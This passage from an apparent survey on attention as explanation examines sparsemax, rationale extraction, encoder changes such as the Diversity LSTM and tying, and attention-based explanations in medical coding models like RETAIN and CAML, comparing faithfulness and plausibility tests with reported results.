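sparsemax(z) = the p that minimises Σₜ (pₜ − zₜ)²

For three words, the permitted sets of weights form a triangle, and sparsemax projects the scores onto it. The projection often lands on an edge or a corner, where at least one weight is zero. To compute it, one subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

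pₜ = max(0, zₜ − τ)

The threshold τ is the number that makes the weights sum to 1. The words of "dull predictable film" had scores of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.2, so τ = (2.0 + 1.3 − 1) / 2 = 1.15.

| Word | Score | Softmax weight | Sparsemax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| predictable | 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| film | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |

"Film" would receive weight only if its score rose above 1.15. Below that point, changing its score doesn't affect any of the three weights, whereas under softmax a change in one score changes every weight. If one word's score is at least 1 higher than all the others, sparsemax gives that word all the weight.

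Martins and Astudillo say that sparsemax can identify which inputs are potentially relevant to a decision, "making the model more interpretable". They tested it on SNLI sentence pairs, using a design from Rocktäschel and colleagues. Accuracy was 82.2% with sparsemax, 82.1% with softmax and 81.0% without attention, so giving some inputs zero weight did not reduce accuracy.

"From Softmax to Sparsemax" supports its claim of interpretability with four sentence pairs from Rocktäschel and colleagues' paper, and says that the few selected words are key to the decision. In one pair, the first sentence describes a girl in a pink coat playing with a yellow toy golf club, and the second says that she is wearing a blue jacket. Only "a pink coat" and "yellow" receive weight. The coat's colour is a good reason to answer "contradiction", but the golf club's colour is not, and the example can't show whether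 "yellow" affected the answer.

A weight of zero guarantees that the vector at that position adds nothing to the weighted sum, so erasing it changes nothing, whereas erasing "film" under softmax changed the score by 0.27. But this guarantee doesn't extend to the word itself, because the encoder may have put information about "film" into the vector at "predictable". Martins and Astudillo's model also has the second route to the output that Rocktäschel and colleagues warned about.

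### Do sparse weights find the influential words?

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent models and small transformers on film reviews from IMDB and SST and on newsgroup posts, using either softmax or sparsemax for attention. They then computed Kendall's τ between the attention weights and two sets of gradient scores, one for the input words and one for the encoder's vectors.

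| Model and collection | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

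With sparsemax, the weights ranked the recurrent models' vectors almost perfectly, but they ranked the words worse than before in four of the six comparisons. Part of the improvement for vectors is built in, because a vector with zero weight also has zero gradient. The transformers' fairly high correlations for words depend on the measure. With leave-one-out scores, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.33, whichever function produced the weights.

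Meister and colleagues also used a version of sparsemax with an adjustable parameter, λ. Raising λ sets more attention weights to zero. On IMDB, the correlation between attention and the influence of words fell as λ rose. They suggest that sparsity may lead the encoder to spread information over more vectors.

Their measurements give this suggestion little support. They computed how evenly the words of a text influence each vector, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). Sparsemax lowered this figure in five of six comparisons, for instance from 0.73 to 0.63 for the transformer on SST. They also report negative correlations, from −0.41 to −0.94, between λ and how evenly influence on the prediction is spread over the words. They interpret this as sparser attention spreading influence more widely, but by their definition of λ it means the opposite.

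The table supports the more modest conclusion that sparse weights alone do not identify a short list of influential words. However, Meister and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity made attention more useful for explaining decisions.

### Sparse attention over shared concepts

The encoder's mixing of words is no obstacle if the attention weights apply to something other than words. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *An Interpretable Knowledge Transfer Model for Knowledge Base Completion*, worked with databases that store facts as triples, such as (Steve Jobs, FounderOf, Apple). Their model predicts missing facts. It represents the first entity, the relation and the second entity as vectors h, r and t, and treats a fact as plausible if this distance is small:

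distance = ‖(Σᵢ αᵢDᵢ)h + r − (Σᵢ βᵢDᵢ)t‖

Each Dᵢ is a matrix that transforms an entity's vector. Xie and colleagues call these matrices concepts. All relations share them, but each relation has its own attention weights, α for the first entity and β for the second. An earlier model gave every relation two matrices of its own, which left rare relations with too few facts to learn from. With shared matrices, the model ranked the right entity in its top ten in 92.0% of cases for the rarest relations in WordNet, a database of word meanings, compared with 74.4% for the earlier model.

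Xie and colleagues cap the number of non-zero weights and apply softmax, rather than sparsemax, to the concepts that remain. To choose the concepts for a relation, they try each concept's matrix alone, measure the model's error on the relation's facts, and keep the matrices with the lowest error.

The heatmaps have relations as rows and concepts as columns. "Hypernym" (a more general word) and "hyponym" (a more specific one) are reverse relations, and one uses the same concepts for its first entity as the other uses for its second. "Won award for" and "was nominated for" use the same concepts with different weights.

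For this model, the shared assumption would be that a relation's highest-weighted matrix has the most effect on which facts the model predicts for that relation. Each matrix is a fixed set of numbers that no encoder mixes with its neighbours, which removes one common reason for the assumption to fail. But a matrix with large entries can still have more effect than one with a higher attention weight. The weights are also the same for every fact with a given relation, so they can't explain why the model predicts one founder of a company and not another.

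Xie and colleagues' method of choosing concepts gives the non-zero weights a better basis than most attention weights have, because each selected matrix has done well on its own. However, doing well alone is closer to sufficiency than to influence. If two matrices do the same job, both may be selected, and removing either would change little. One could test the assumption by removing a matrix, rescaling the remaining weights and measuring how far the right entity falls in the ranking, but Xie and colleagues rely on the heatmaps.

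Their main claim needs no such test, because it concerns which relations share which matrices, and a zero weight means that a relation does not use a matrix. The names given to the matrices are less certain, because readers have to guess what each matrix stands for from the relations that share it.

### Selecting words before predicting

Sparsemax removes vectors after the encoder has mixed the words. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, removed the words themselves beforehand. One network, the selector, reads the text and marks each word as selected or not. Another, the predictor, receives only the selected words, which form the rationale. Training minimises

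cost = squared prediction error + λ₁ × (selected words) + λ₂ × (switches)

A switch is a change between a selected and an unselected word, so the last term favours whole phrases. Three adjacent words in the middle of a review involve two switches, while three separate words involve six. With λ₂ set to twice λ₁, as in Lei and colleagues' main experiment, the penalties are 7λ₁ and 15λ₁.

The selector is trained without labels for the correct words, so it has to find selections that keep the loss low. A review of 145 words, the average length in the data, has about 4 × 10⁴³ possible selections, and training therefore samples a few at a time. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes the objective as difficult to optimise for this reason. According to the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), Bastings and colleagues improved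 the results in 2019 with a different training method.

Lei and colleagues used beer reviews in which people had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. For 994 reviews, annotators had marked which sentences concerned which aspect. The researchers measured precision as the percentage of selected words that fell in a sentence about the right aspect. For comparison, they also took the highest-weighted words from an attention model, limited to a similar share of the text.

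| Aspect | Share of text selected | Attention model | Selector, independent choices | Selector, choices that depend on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13–14% | 80.6% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| Smell | 7% | 88.4% | 93.8% | 95.1% |
| Palate | 7% | 65.3% | 79.3% | 80.2% |

In the 2017 doctoral thesis *Interpretable Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, Lei likewise reports performance of over 90% against manually annotated rationales.

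These figures measure plausibility. The ratings for different aspects of a beer were strongly correlated (63.5% on average), so a model could predict the rating for appearance partly from remarks about smell. Its rationale would then correctly show which words the predictor had received, but would count as a mistake in this test. Lei and colleagues avoided the problem by training on reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

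#### What the selection guarantees

The design guarantees faithfulness without annotators. Unselected words can't reach the predictor, so the rationale contains all the text the predictor used. If the model is still accurate, the selected words are sufficient for that predictor. When Lei and colleagues trained the model to predict all the ratings, its error with few words selected was close to that of a network given the full review.

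The rationale does not explain why the selector chose those words. The selector reads the entire review, and its choice can itself carry information. For example, it might select "a" from every good review and "the" from every bad one. The predictor would soon learn this code, and the penalties would not discourage it, because a rationale can't be shorter than one word. Bai and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in attention weights. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) notes that researchers usually train the two networks cooperatively, which would allow the networks to develop such a code.

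A rationale also doesn't show how the predictor used the words in it. A reader who sees the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" can't tell whether the high rating depended on "pleasant", on the colour or on the combination. The predictor is itself a recurrent network, so the question of which words influenced the prediction remains, but for a handful of words instead of 145.

### Keeping the encoder's vectors apart

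Another approach keeps softmax attention and changes the encoder. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, trace the weak effect of shuffled weights to the similarity of an LSTM's vectors. If the vectors at all positions are nearly the same, any set of weights gives nearly the same average. They measure this similarity as conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors:

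conicity = (1/T) Σₜ cos(hₜ, mean of h₁ … h_T)

The measure is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. It was between 0.43 and 0.77 for LSTMs trained on 14 text datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors in random directions.

They tried two remedies. The Orthogonal LSTM removes from each new vector the part that points in the average direction of the vectors before it. The Diversity LSTM keeps the usual equations but adds conicity, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. The table gives results for the ordinary LSTM first, then the Diversity LSTM. The last column is the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradient scores.

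| Task | Accuracy | Conicity | Correlation with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 89.5% → 88.5% | 0.69 → 0.08 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% → 95.4% | 0.53 → 0.06 | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| Paraphrased questions (Quora) | 78.7% → 78.4% | 0.59 → 0.04 | 0.19 → 0.58 |
| Questions about CNN stories | 63.1% → 58.2% | 0.45 → 0.06 | 0.58 → 0.75 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 78.2% → 77.0% | 0.56 → 0.12 | 0.58 → 0.51 |

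The correlation rose in every collection except SNLI. On IMDB, the ordinary LSTM's Pearson correlation was 0.80, whereas Jain and Wallace had found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.37. The models were not identical, but the choice of measure probably explains much of the gap. Pearson's correlation depends mainly on the few words with large weights, and Mohankumar and colleagues call Kendall's τ misleading because the many words with small weights add noise to it.

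They also repeated the erasure and shuffling tests. In the new models, erasing vectors in order of attention weight changed the answer sooner in several datasets, and shuffling the weights changed the output much more. In another test, they trained a selector like Lei and colleagues' to find a short extract from which each model could still predict well. On IMDB, the ordinary LSTM put 47% of its attention on its extract and the Diversity LSTM put 76%, although the Diversity LSTM's extract was shorter.

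The heatmaps also became more plausible. The share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. Fifteen annotators compared heatmaps from the two models and preferred the Diversity LSTM's for 72% of Yelp reviews and 62% of SNLI pairs.

Low conicity makes the weights matter more, but it does not guarantee that a vector represents its word. It only means that the vectors differ from one another, and a vector can differ from the others because of information it carries from elsewhere in the text. The gradient and extract tests are more important evidence because both concern the words.

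### Tying each vector to its word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, addressed the connection between vector and word directly. Classification gives an LSTM no reason to keep information about a neutral word, so they added one. Their "tying" method penalises the distance between each encoder vector and the embedding of its word:

penalty = (δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

δ sets the strength of the penalty. In another version, the model must also predict randomly masked words from its vectors while it learns to classify. The table shows F1, from 0 to 100, for models with additive attention. The numbers in brackets are the changes in F1 after shuffling the weights.

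| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST reviews | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| IMDB reviews | 88.3 (−13.4) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Business or world news | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| Hockey or baseball | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| Anaemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

Both methods made predictions depend much more on the learned weights and lowered F1 slightly. The effect was less consistent with dot-product attention, where masked-word training made the models slightly less sensitive to shuffling on both sets of film reviews. A simpler remedy, appending each word's embedding to its vector, made hardly any difference on IMDB, presumably because the model could still use the other half of the vector.

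Tutek and Šnajder also explain why shuffling has so little effect on ordinary models. They computed what the classifier would predict if all the attention were on a single position, and averaged the probability of the correct class over all positions. For news articles, this average was 0.89 in the ordinary model and 0.62 with tying, where 0.5 would be neutral. So in the ordinary model, the vector at almost any word, even one like "was", is enough for the right answer. With tying, most words are close to neutral and only a few support the prediction.

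These results show that the weights matter, but not that the highest-weighted word matters most. Tutek and Šnajder also define a faithful set of weights as one that favours the words a human reader would judge relevant, a property Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that the method is not foolproof and that one bad explanation could affect a real decision.

Tutek and Šnajder also tested deeper encoders. When they shuffled the attention weights in ordinary three-layer LSTMs, F1 fell by at most 1.4 points on the four tasks they tried, so heatmaps from those models show almost nothing about what the predictions depended on. With tying, F1 still fell by 12.8 to 39.3 points. They call these experiments preliminary and far from conclusive.

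### A language model built for attribution

Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues trained on masked text, is also meant to be interpretable by design, but its explanations use masking instead of attention weights. The attribution for an input token is the change in the output's score when that token is masked.

Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The model must have met the kind of change used to test it during training, and the attribution must predict the effect of that change:

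|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Here ξ is the permitted error. The condition always holds for a single token, because the attribution is defined as the observed change. It tests the attributions only when several tokens are masked together. If the same evidence appears twice, masking either copy alone may change nothing, so the attributions would wrongly predict that masking both has no effect.

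The model also attributes its outputs to concepts. A module between the transformer and the output layer splits the score of each possible next token into a sum:

score = contributions of the concepts + remainder

The split is exact, as in RETAIN, because the model computes the score by adding these parts. An automatic system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, each with a short description. The numbers can be right even when a description is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Changing this concept would have the predicted effect on the score, but a reader would misunderstand why.

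To check the approach at different scales, they trained a series of models and tracked four measures:

- how accurately the model predicts the concepts in a text
- how cleanly it separates labelled concepts from other information
- how much of the prediction passes through concepts and not the remainder
- how well the concepts' vectors match their labels

All four measures improved with more training compute. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is good evidence that such a constraint need not make a language model much weaker. But the measures all concern concepts, so they don't test how well the effects of masking single tokens predict the effect of masking several.

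## Health records and medical coding

Doctors and hospital coding staff often want a reason before they act on a model's prediction, and several medical models provide attention weights as that reason. Two early examples are RETAIN, which predicts illness from a patient's earlier visits, and CAML, which assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital notes.

### How RETAIN divides a prediction among visits

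Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, wanted the accuracy of a recurrent network together with predictions that doctors could interpret. Their input is a sequence of visits, each with a set of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Most early attention models have a recurrent encoder and compute the weights with a simple function. RETAIN does the reverse, with simple vectors for the visits and recurrent networks for the weights:

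1. The model adds up the embeddings of all the codes recorded at a visit. The sum, vⱼ, represents visit j.
2. A recurrent network processes the visits from the latest to the earliest, and softmax turns its outputs into one attention weight, αⱼ, for each visit.
3. A second recurrent network, running in the same direction, produces a vector βⱼ for each visit. It has one number between −1 and 1 for each entry of vⱼ.
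4. The model multiplies vⱼ by βⱼ entry by entry, multiplies the result by αⱼ, and adds up the results for all visits.
5. An output layer multiplies this sum by learned numbers w and adds a constant b. The result is a score, which the model converts into a probability.

Choi and colleagues call the numbers in βⱼ variable-level attention because they adjust the parts of a visit rather than the visit as a whole. Unlike the usual attention weights, these numbers can be negative and need not sum to 1.

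The codes' embeddings pass only through sums and multiplications, so the score splits exactly into one part for each code at each visit. Replacing vⱼ with the sum of its codes' embeddings eₖ gives

score = b + Σⱼ Σₖ αⱼ w · (βⱼ ⊙ eₖ)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and k runs over the codes recorded at visit j. The contribution of one code at one visit is therefore

contribution = αⱼ w · (βⱼ ⊙ eₖ)

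The attention weight can mislead. Suppose, for example, that each embedding is a single number, w is 1, b is 0, and a patient has made two visits.

| Visit | α | β | Code | Embedding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 0.70 | 0.5 | Irregular heartbeat | 1.0 | +0.35 |
| Recent | 0.70 | 0.5 | Drug for irregular heartbeat | −0.8 | −0.28 |
| Earlier | 0.30 | 0.8 | Heart valve disease | 1.5 | +0.36 |

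The recent visit has more than twice the weight of the earlier one, but its two codes nearly cancel out, so it adds only 0.07 to the score. The earlier visit adds 0.36, about five times as much.

Choi and colleagues use the full formula to find influential codes, but they find influential visits by looking only for the largest α, a method they call straightforward. This applies the shared assumption to visits, although they could have added up the contributions of each visit's codes without any extra theory.

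#### What the formula leaves out

Choi and colleagues derive the contributions while holding α and β fixed. In the example, removing the drug under that assumption would raise the score by 0.28, from 0.43 to 0.71. But deleting the drug from the record and rerunning the model would make both recurrent networks produce new values for α and β. If only α changed, to 0.50 for each visit, the score would be 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85, a rise of 0.42.

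The formula therefore shows exactly how the score adds up for one record, but not how the score would change if the record did. Jain and Wallace's gradient score has the same limitation. The limitation is more serious in RETAIN, because only the networks that compute α and β can relate one visit to another.

#### Accuracy and the one patient

The data came from 263,683 patients of the US health provider Sutter Health, who had made about 14.4 million visits. To test how well models predicted heart failure, Choi and colleagues selected 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 similar patients who did not, and used records from the 18 months before the diagnosis. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it (0.5 for guessing).

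| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on counts of codes | 0.7900 |
| Simple neural network on counts of codes | 0.8256 |
| Recurrent network | 0.8706 |
| Recurrent encoder with attention over visits | 0.8624 |
| The same, with weights from a reverse-order network | 0.8717 |
| RETAIN | 0.8705 |

The estimated standard deviation is about 0.008 for both RETAIN and the recurrent network. RETAIN therefore did as well as the recurrent network and far better than logistic regression, so its simpler visit vectors did not measurably reduce its accuracy.

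The evidence for interpretability is much weaker, because it rests on one patient in the test set. This patient had skin problems for some time, then an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries, and finally a diagnosis of heart failure. The early skin codes contributed little to the prediction and the recent heart codes contributed a lot, as a doctor would expect.

Choi and colleagues also reversed the order of the patient's visits, which lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 9.0%. A plain sum of visits does not depend on their order, so the whole difference must have come from changes in α and β. This is good evidence that the weights mattered for this patient, but not that the visit with the largest α mattered most.

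Adding two heart drugs to the record lowered the predicted risk to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions, and they also reduced the contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit. The formula does not count this indirect effect as part of the drugs' contributions.

Choi and colleagues write that the result suggests proper medication can help the patient reduce the risk of heart failure. The result does not support this, because it shows how the model's score changes with a code, and the model learned that relationship from records of who later became ill, not from an experiment with the drugs.

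### CAML and the physician's rating

Hospitals record diagnoses and procedures as standard codes for billing and statistics. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, introduced CAML to assign these codes to discharge summaries, which describe a whole hospital stay. Their main collection, MIMIC-III, has 8,922 codes. The average summary has about 1,500 words and 16 codes.

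CAML's encoder is convolutional, and each of its vectors combines ten neighbouring words. For each code ℓ, the model has a separate learned query qℓ, so it produces a separate attention distribution:

αₙ = softmax(qℓ · hₙ)

CAML then averages the vectors hₙ with these weights and computes the probability of the code from that average alone. The design avoids two problems of earlier classifiers. CAML can highlight one phrase for pneumonia and another for a broken hip, whereas Yang and colleagues' model used the same weights for every topic. The convolutional encoder also computes each vector from only the words near its position in the text.

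CAML's attention weights do not show whether a phrase counts for or against a code. The output layer multiplies the attention-weighted average by another learned vector, wℓ, so the phrase at position n contributes αₙ(wℓ · hₙ) to the score. This contribution can be negative even for the phrase with the highest weight. CAML's explanations show only αₙ, although the model's design would allow the score to be split exactly into each phrase's contribution, as in RETAIN.

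The separate weights clearly improved accuracy. CAML's F1 over all pairs of notes and codes was 0.539, compared with 0.419 for a convolutional network without attention.

#### One hundred predictions

To test the explanations, Mullenbach and colleagues took a random sample of 100 predicted codes. For each code, they extracted the four-word phrase that CAML weighted most highly, with five words of context on either side. They did the same with three other methods. A physician saw the code, its description and the four extracts, without the names of the methods, and selected the extracts that adequately explained the code.

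| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Matching the text to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Description matching finds the phrase in the note most similar to the code's official description, without using CAML. It therefore cannot explain why CAML chose a code, yet the physician rated it about as highly as CAML's attention. Differences of two in a hundred are too small to rank the two methods. The comparison also somewhat favoured description matching, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the cases where it found no match, about 12% of all note-code pairs.

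The rating measures only plausibility. The physician judged whether a phrase was a good reason for a code, and nobody removed the phrase to see whether CAML's prediction changed. In one printed example, for systolic heart failure, CAML extracted a phrase about a leaking heart valve, while logistic regression extracted "systolic dysfunction". The physician marked only the logistic regression phrase as informative. If CAML based its prediction on the valve, its extract was a faithful explanation and a useful warning about the model, but the test counted it as a failure.

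A year after co-writing the CAML paper, Sarah Wiegreffe worked with Pinter on the best-known defence of attention as explanation. They argue in part that an explanation may only need to be plausible, which is the only property CAML's evaluation tested.

#### Attempts to repeat the rating

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, tried to reproduce the physician's results. Mullenbach and colleagues shared the ratings, but no record remained of which method had produced which extract, so Wood-Doughty and colleagues rebuilt the methods and matched them to the extracts as well as they could. The number of informative extracts rose from 46 to 54 for CAML and from 36 to 46 for the network without attention, and stayed at 48 for description matching. This moved CAML ahead of description matching, so the order of the methods evidently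 depends on details that a single set of 100 ratings cannot settle.

They proposed a different kind of explanation. For each code, they trained a linear model to imitate the predictions of DR-CAML, a version of CAML that also learns from the codes' descriptions. A linear model's coefficients show directly how much each word counts. The imitation was fairly close, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two models' outputs.

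Wood-Doughty and colleagues treat agreement between the linear model's predictions and the convolutional network's as a measure of faithfulness. But two models can make the same predictions through different computations, as the dispute over alternative attention weights showed. A linear model that ignores word order computes its predictions differently from a convolutional network. The measure is most useful when the two models disagree, because then the linear model's coefficients clearly do not explain the original prediction.

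### Evidence marked by professional coders

One physician's rating could not easily serve as a benchmark for later models, so for *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired professional coders to mark the words that justify each code in MIMIC-III records. The collection covers 302 hospital stays coded for inpatient billing, with 3,934 marked passages averaging about two words. The inpatient coders agreed only moderately before discussing their differences (0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because they had marked the same evidence in different places. After review, agreement was 0.97.

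The coders of these records marked only enough evidence to justify a code, not every mention of it. A model that highlights a second mention of "hypertension" may therefore lose points for a good explanation.

Cheng and colleagues measured how well highly weighted words matched the words coders had marked as evidence. F1 was 21.4 out of 100 for CAML and 36.2 for a newer convolutional model's attention. One of CAML's three training runs did much better than the other two. When they also trained the newer model's attention weights to match the coders' evidence, its F1 rose to 43.0.

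That extra training hardly affected the choice of codes. On the development set, F1 for the codes was 58.3 without any marked evidence and 58.1 with all of it. The heatmaps became more like a coder's reasoning, but these results alone don't show whether the model relied more on the right words or only learned to highlight them.

### Testing what the coding model relied on

Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, found that most studies of explainable coding had used attention weights without comparing them with other methods, and that none had tested faithfulness. They made that comparison and tested faithfulness, using a transformer encoder whose final attention layer has separate weights for each code. They trained ten versions of the model with different random seeds.

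The table gives average results for the version trained in the ordinary way. Comprehensiveness is the relative drop in the predicted probability when the researchers mask the top-ranked tokens, so higher is better. Their sufficiency score is the drop when they mask low-ranked tokens, so lower is better.

| Method | F1 against coders' evidence | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
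| Attention | 36.6 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Gradient × input | 31.6 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Attention × gradient for the weight | 34.8 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Attention × (gradient × input) | 41.5 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

Attention does better here than in many of the tests on film reviews. Masking the tokens it ranked highest removed most of the predicted probability, and attention beat the gradient methods on this measure. But the tokens it ranked low also mattered more than those the gradient methods ranked low, so attention missed more of what the model used. The test masks up to 100 tokens, far more than the single phrase CAML displays, so a good score does not establish that the darkest phrase is the most influential.

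The best method overall, which Edin and colleagues call AttInGrad, multiplies a token's attention weight by its gradient × input score. It improved on attention in all three columns. Multiplying the attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight, as Serrano and Smith did, brought no such improvement, probably because their gradient concerns the vector at a position, while the gradient in AttInGrad goes back through the encoder to the word.

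#### Weight on punctuation

The attention results also varied about three times as much between training runs as the gradient results. Edin and colleagues traced much of this variation to tokens with no letters or digits, such as brackets and line breaks. These make up 32.2% of the tokens in the test notes but only 5.8% of the tokens that coders marked as evidence. Attention did much worse on plausibility and comprehensiveness in training runs where more of these tokens were among the five with the highest weights.

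Edin and colleagues suggest that the encoder stores information about the surrounding text in these tokens and that the final attention layer retrieves it. Training does not determine where the encoder puts this information, so its location can differ from run to run. If they are right, the weight on a bracket may reflect the real influence of the vector at that position, even though the bracket itself is meaningless to a reader. Setting the scores of all such tokens to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5 to 40.2, still below AttInGrad's 41.5.

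Edin and colleagues also examined the training method of Cheng and colleagues, which trains the attention weights to match the marked evidence. It raised F1 from 36.6 to 42.2 for attention, but only from 31.6 to 32.0 for gradient × input. If the model had begun to rely on better evidence, both scores should have risen noticeably. Edin and colleagues therefore suspect that the training mainly changes what the attention weights show rather than what evidence the model uses.

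#### How useful the highlights are to a coder

Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, examined the same models from a coder's point of view, using AttInGrad for the highlights. Their best model highlighted at least one correct token in about 80% of cases. Exact matches were much rarer, but a coder may only need to find the right part of a long note. When the highlights did not overlap with the marked evidence, about half of them had nearly the same wording as the evidence, such as "obese" for "obesity", but appeared elsewhere in the note.

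Beckh and colleagues also found that, for most codes, the marked evidence shares few or no words with the official description. Description matching would therefore often miss the evidence a coder looks for, even though it did as well as CAML in the physician's rating.

### Clinical models since 2021

Attention has remained a common explanation in this field. Hu and Teng (2021), in *An Explainable CNN Approach for Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Text*, adopted CAML's separate weights and explicitly stated the assumption that the highest value marks the snippet most important for predicting the code. *Beyond Label Attention*, a 2024 paper on medical coding, describes variants of this design as the most prevalent in the field because they handle long notes efficiently. *Loyola at ArchEHR-QA 2025* applies attention to a newer task, finding the sentences in clinical notes that support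 an answer to a patient's question. Its best system combines attention with clustering.

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, use attention to forecast measurements such as those taken in intensive care. They test their weights by erasure and report that the results support the model's faithfulness. The design helps because each value vector describes a single variable, such as heart rate, and no encoder mixes it with others.

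The model's equations also limit what a heatmap can show. The model computes the weights from the identity of the variables, whether each has a reading, and how long ago it was taken, but not from the value of the reading. A dangerously high potassium level would therefore get the same weight as a normal one taken at the same time. The model also adds the last reading of the variable being forecast directly to the forecast, so the attention layers supply only a correction to that reading.

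*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six explanation methods on models that used hospital records to predict death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes. The researchers scored each method by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. One of them, Jimeng Sun, had also worked on RETAIN and CAML.

For models with attention, the most faithful method weights the attention maps by their gradients. It beat integrated gradients in four of six combinations of model and task and was about 15 times faster. It beat each of the other methods in at least five of the six. Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is an efficient and faithful tool "when leveraged properly". They did not test raw attention weights, so their result supports combining attention with gradients, not the simpler heatmap reading that RETAIN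 and CAML encouraged.

Some recent work explains predictions without using attention weights. *INTERVenE* (2026), a transformer for health records, scores each token by how sensitive the prediction is to it.

### What a coder or clinician could get wrong

A coder has to find support for each code in the note, so a plausible highlight may be enough if the coder reads the highlighted passage and judges it independently.

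Edin and colleagues warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations could convince coders to accept incorrect codes and put patients at risk. A coder in a hurry might accept a code for pneumonia because the word "pneumonia" is highlighted, even though the sentence goes on to rule pneumonia out. A coder might also reject a correct code because the most strongly highlighted token is a bracket. In many health systems, the codes determine how much a hospital is paid, so either error can also lead to a wrong bill.

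Unfaithful highlights are more harmful when people use them to decide how much to trust a model. Suppose a model assigns the code for pneumonia whenever a note contains a heading that only one ward uses, while its heatmap highlights "cough". The hospital might then use the model in other wards, where the heading never appears and the model misses most cases.

A clinician using a model like RETAIN has less to check the explanation against, because heart failure has not happened yet and no passage in the record can confirm the prediction. In the example with two visits, a clinician who followed the attention weights would concentrate on the recent visit for an irregular heartbeat and might not follow up on the valve disease recorded earlier, which contributed far more to the predicted risk. The full contribution formula would correct that mistake. But it would not stop a clinician from taking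 the drug's negative contribution as a reason to prescribe it, because the formula describes the drug's effect on the model's score, not on the patient.

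## Source tracing, error detection and token pruning in large language models

In medical coding, a person looks at the highlighted words and decides what to do, but with large language models, attention weights increasingly feed into software instead. Developers use them to find the passages behind an answer, flag statements that the supplied text does not support, and choose tokens the model can discard. These uses depend on different properties of the weights, and their failures show up differently.

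| Use | What has to be true of the weights | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing an answer with average attention | Top input, for that answer | Removing the top passage leaves the answer unchanged |
| Tracing with learned or selected heads | Top input, but only for that combination of heads | The same deletion test, or a test with known sources |
| Detecting unsupported statements | None of the three readings, only a recurring pattern | Wrong predictions on labelled text |
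| Discarding text or image tokens | Low-weight tokens are dispensable on average | Lower accuracy than with all the tokens |
| Showing a heatmap as evidence of reasoning | Top input, for that output | Nothing in the heatmap would show it |

### Tracing an answer to its sources

The simplest tracer scores a passage by the average attention weight from the answer's tokens to the passage's tokens, over all heads and layers. The average includes many heads that don't help locate evidence. It also includes the weight on attention sinks, which provides little information about any passage. In Mistral-7B, these sinks receive about 60% of all attention weight, according to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026).

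#### Learning how much each head should count

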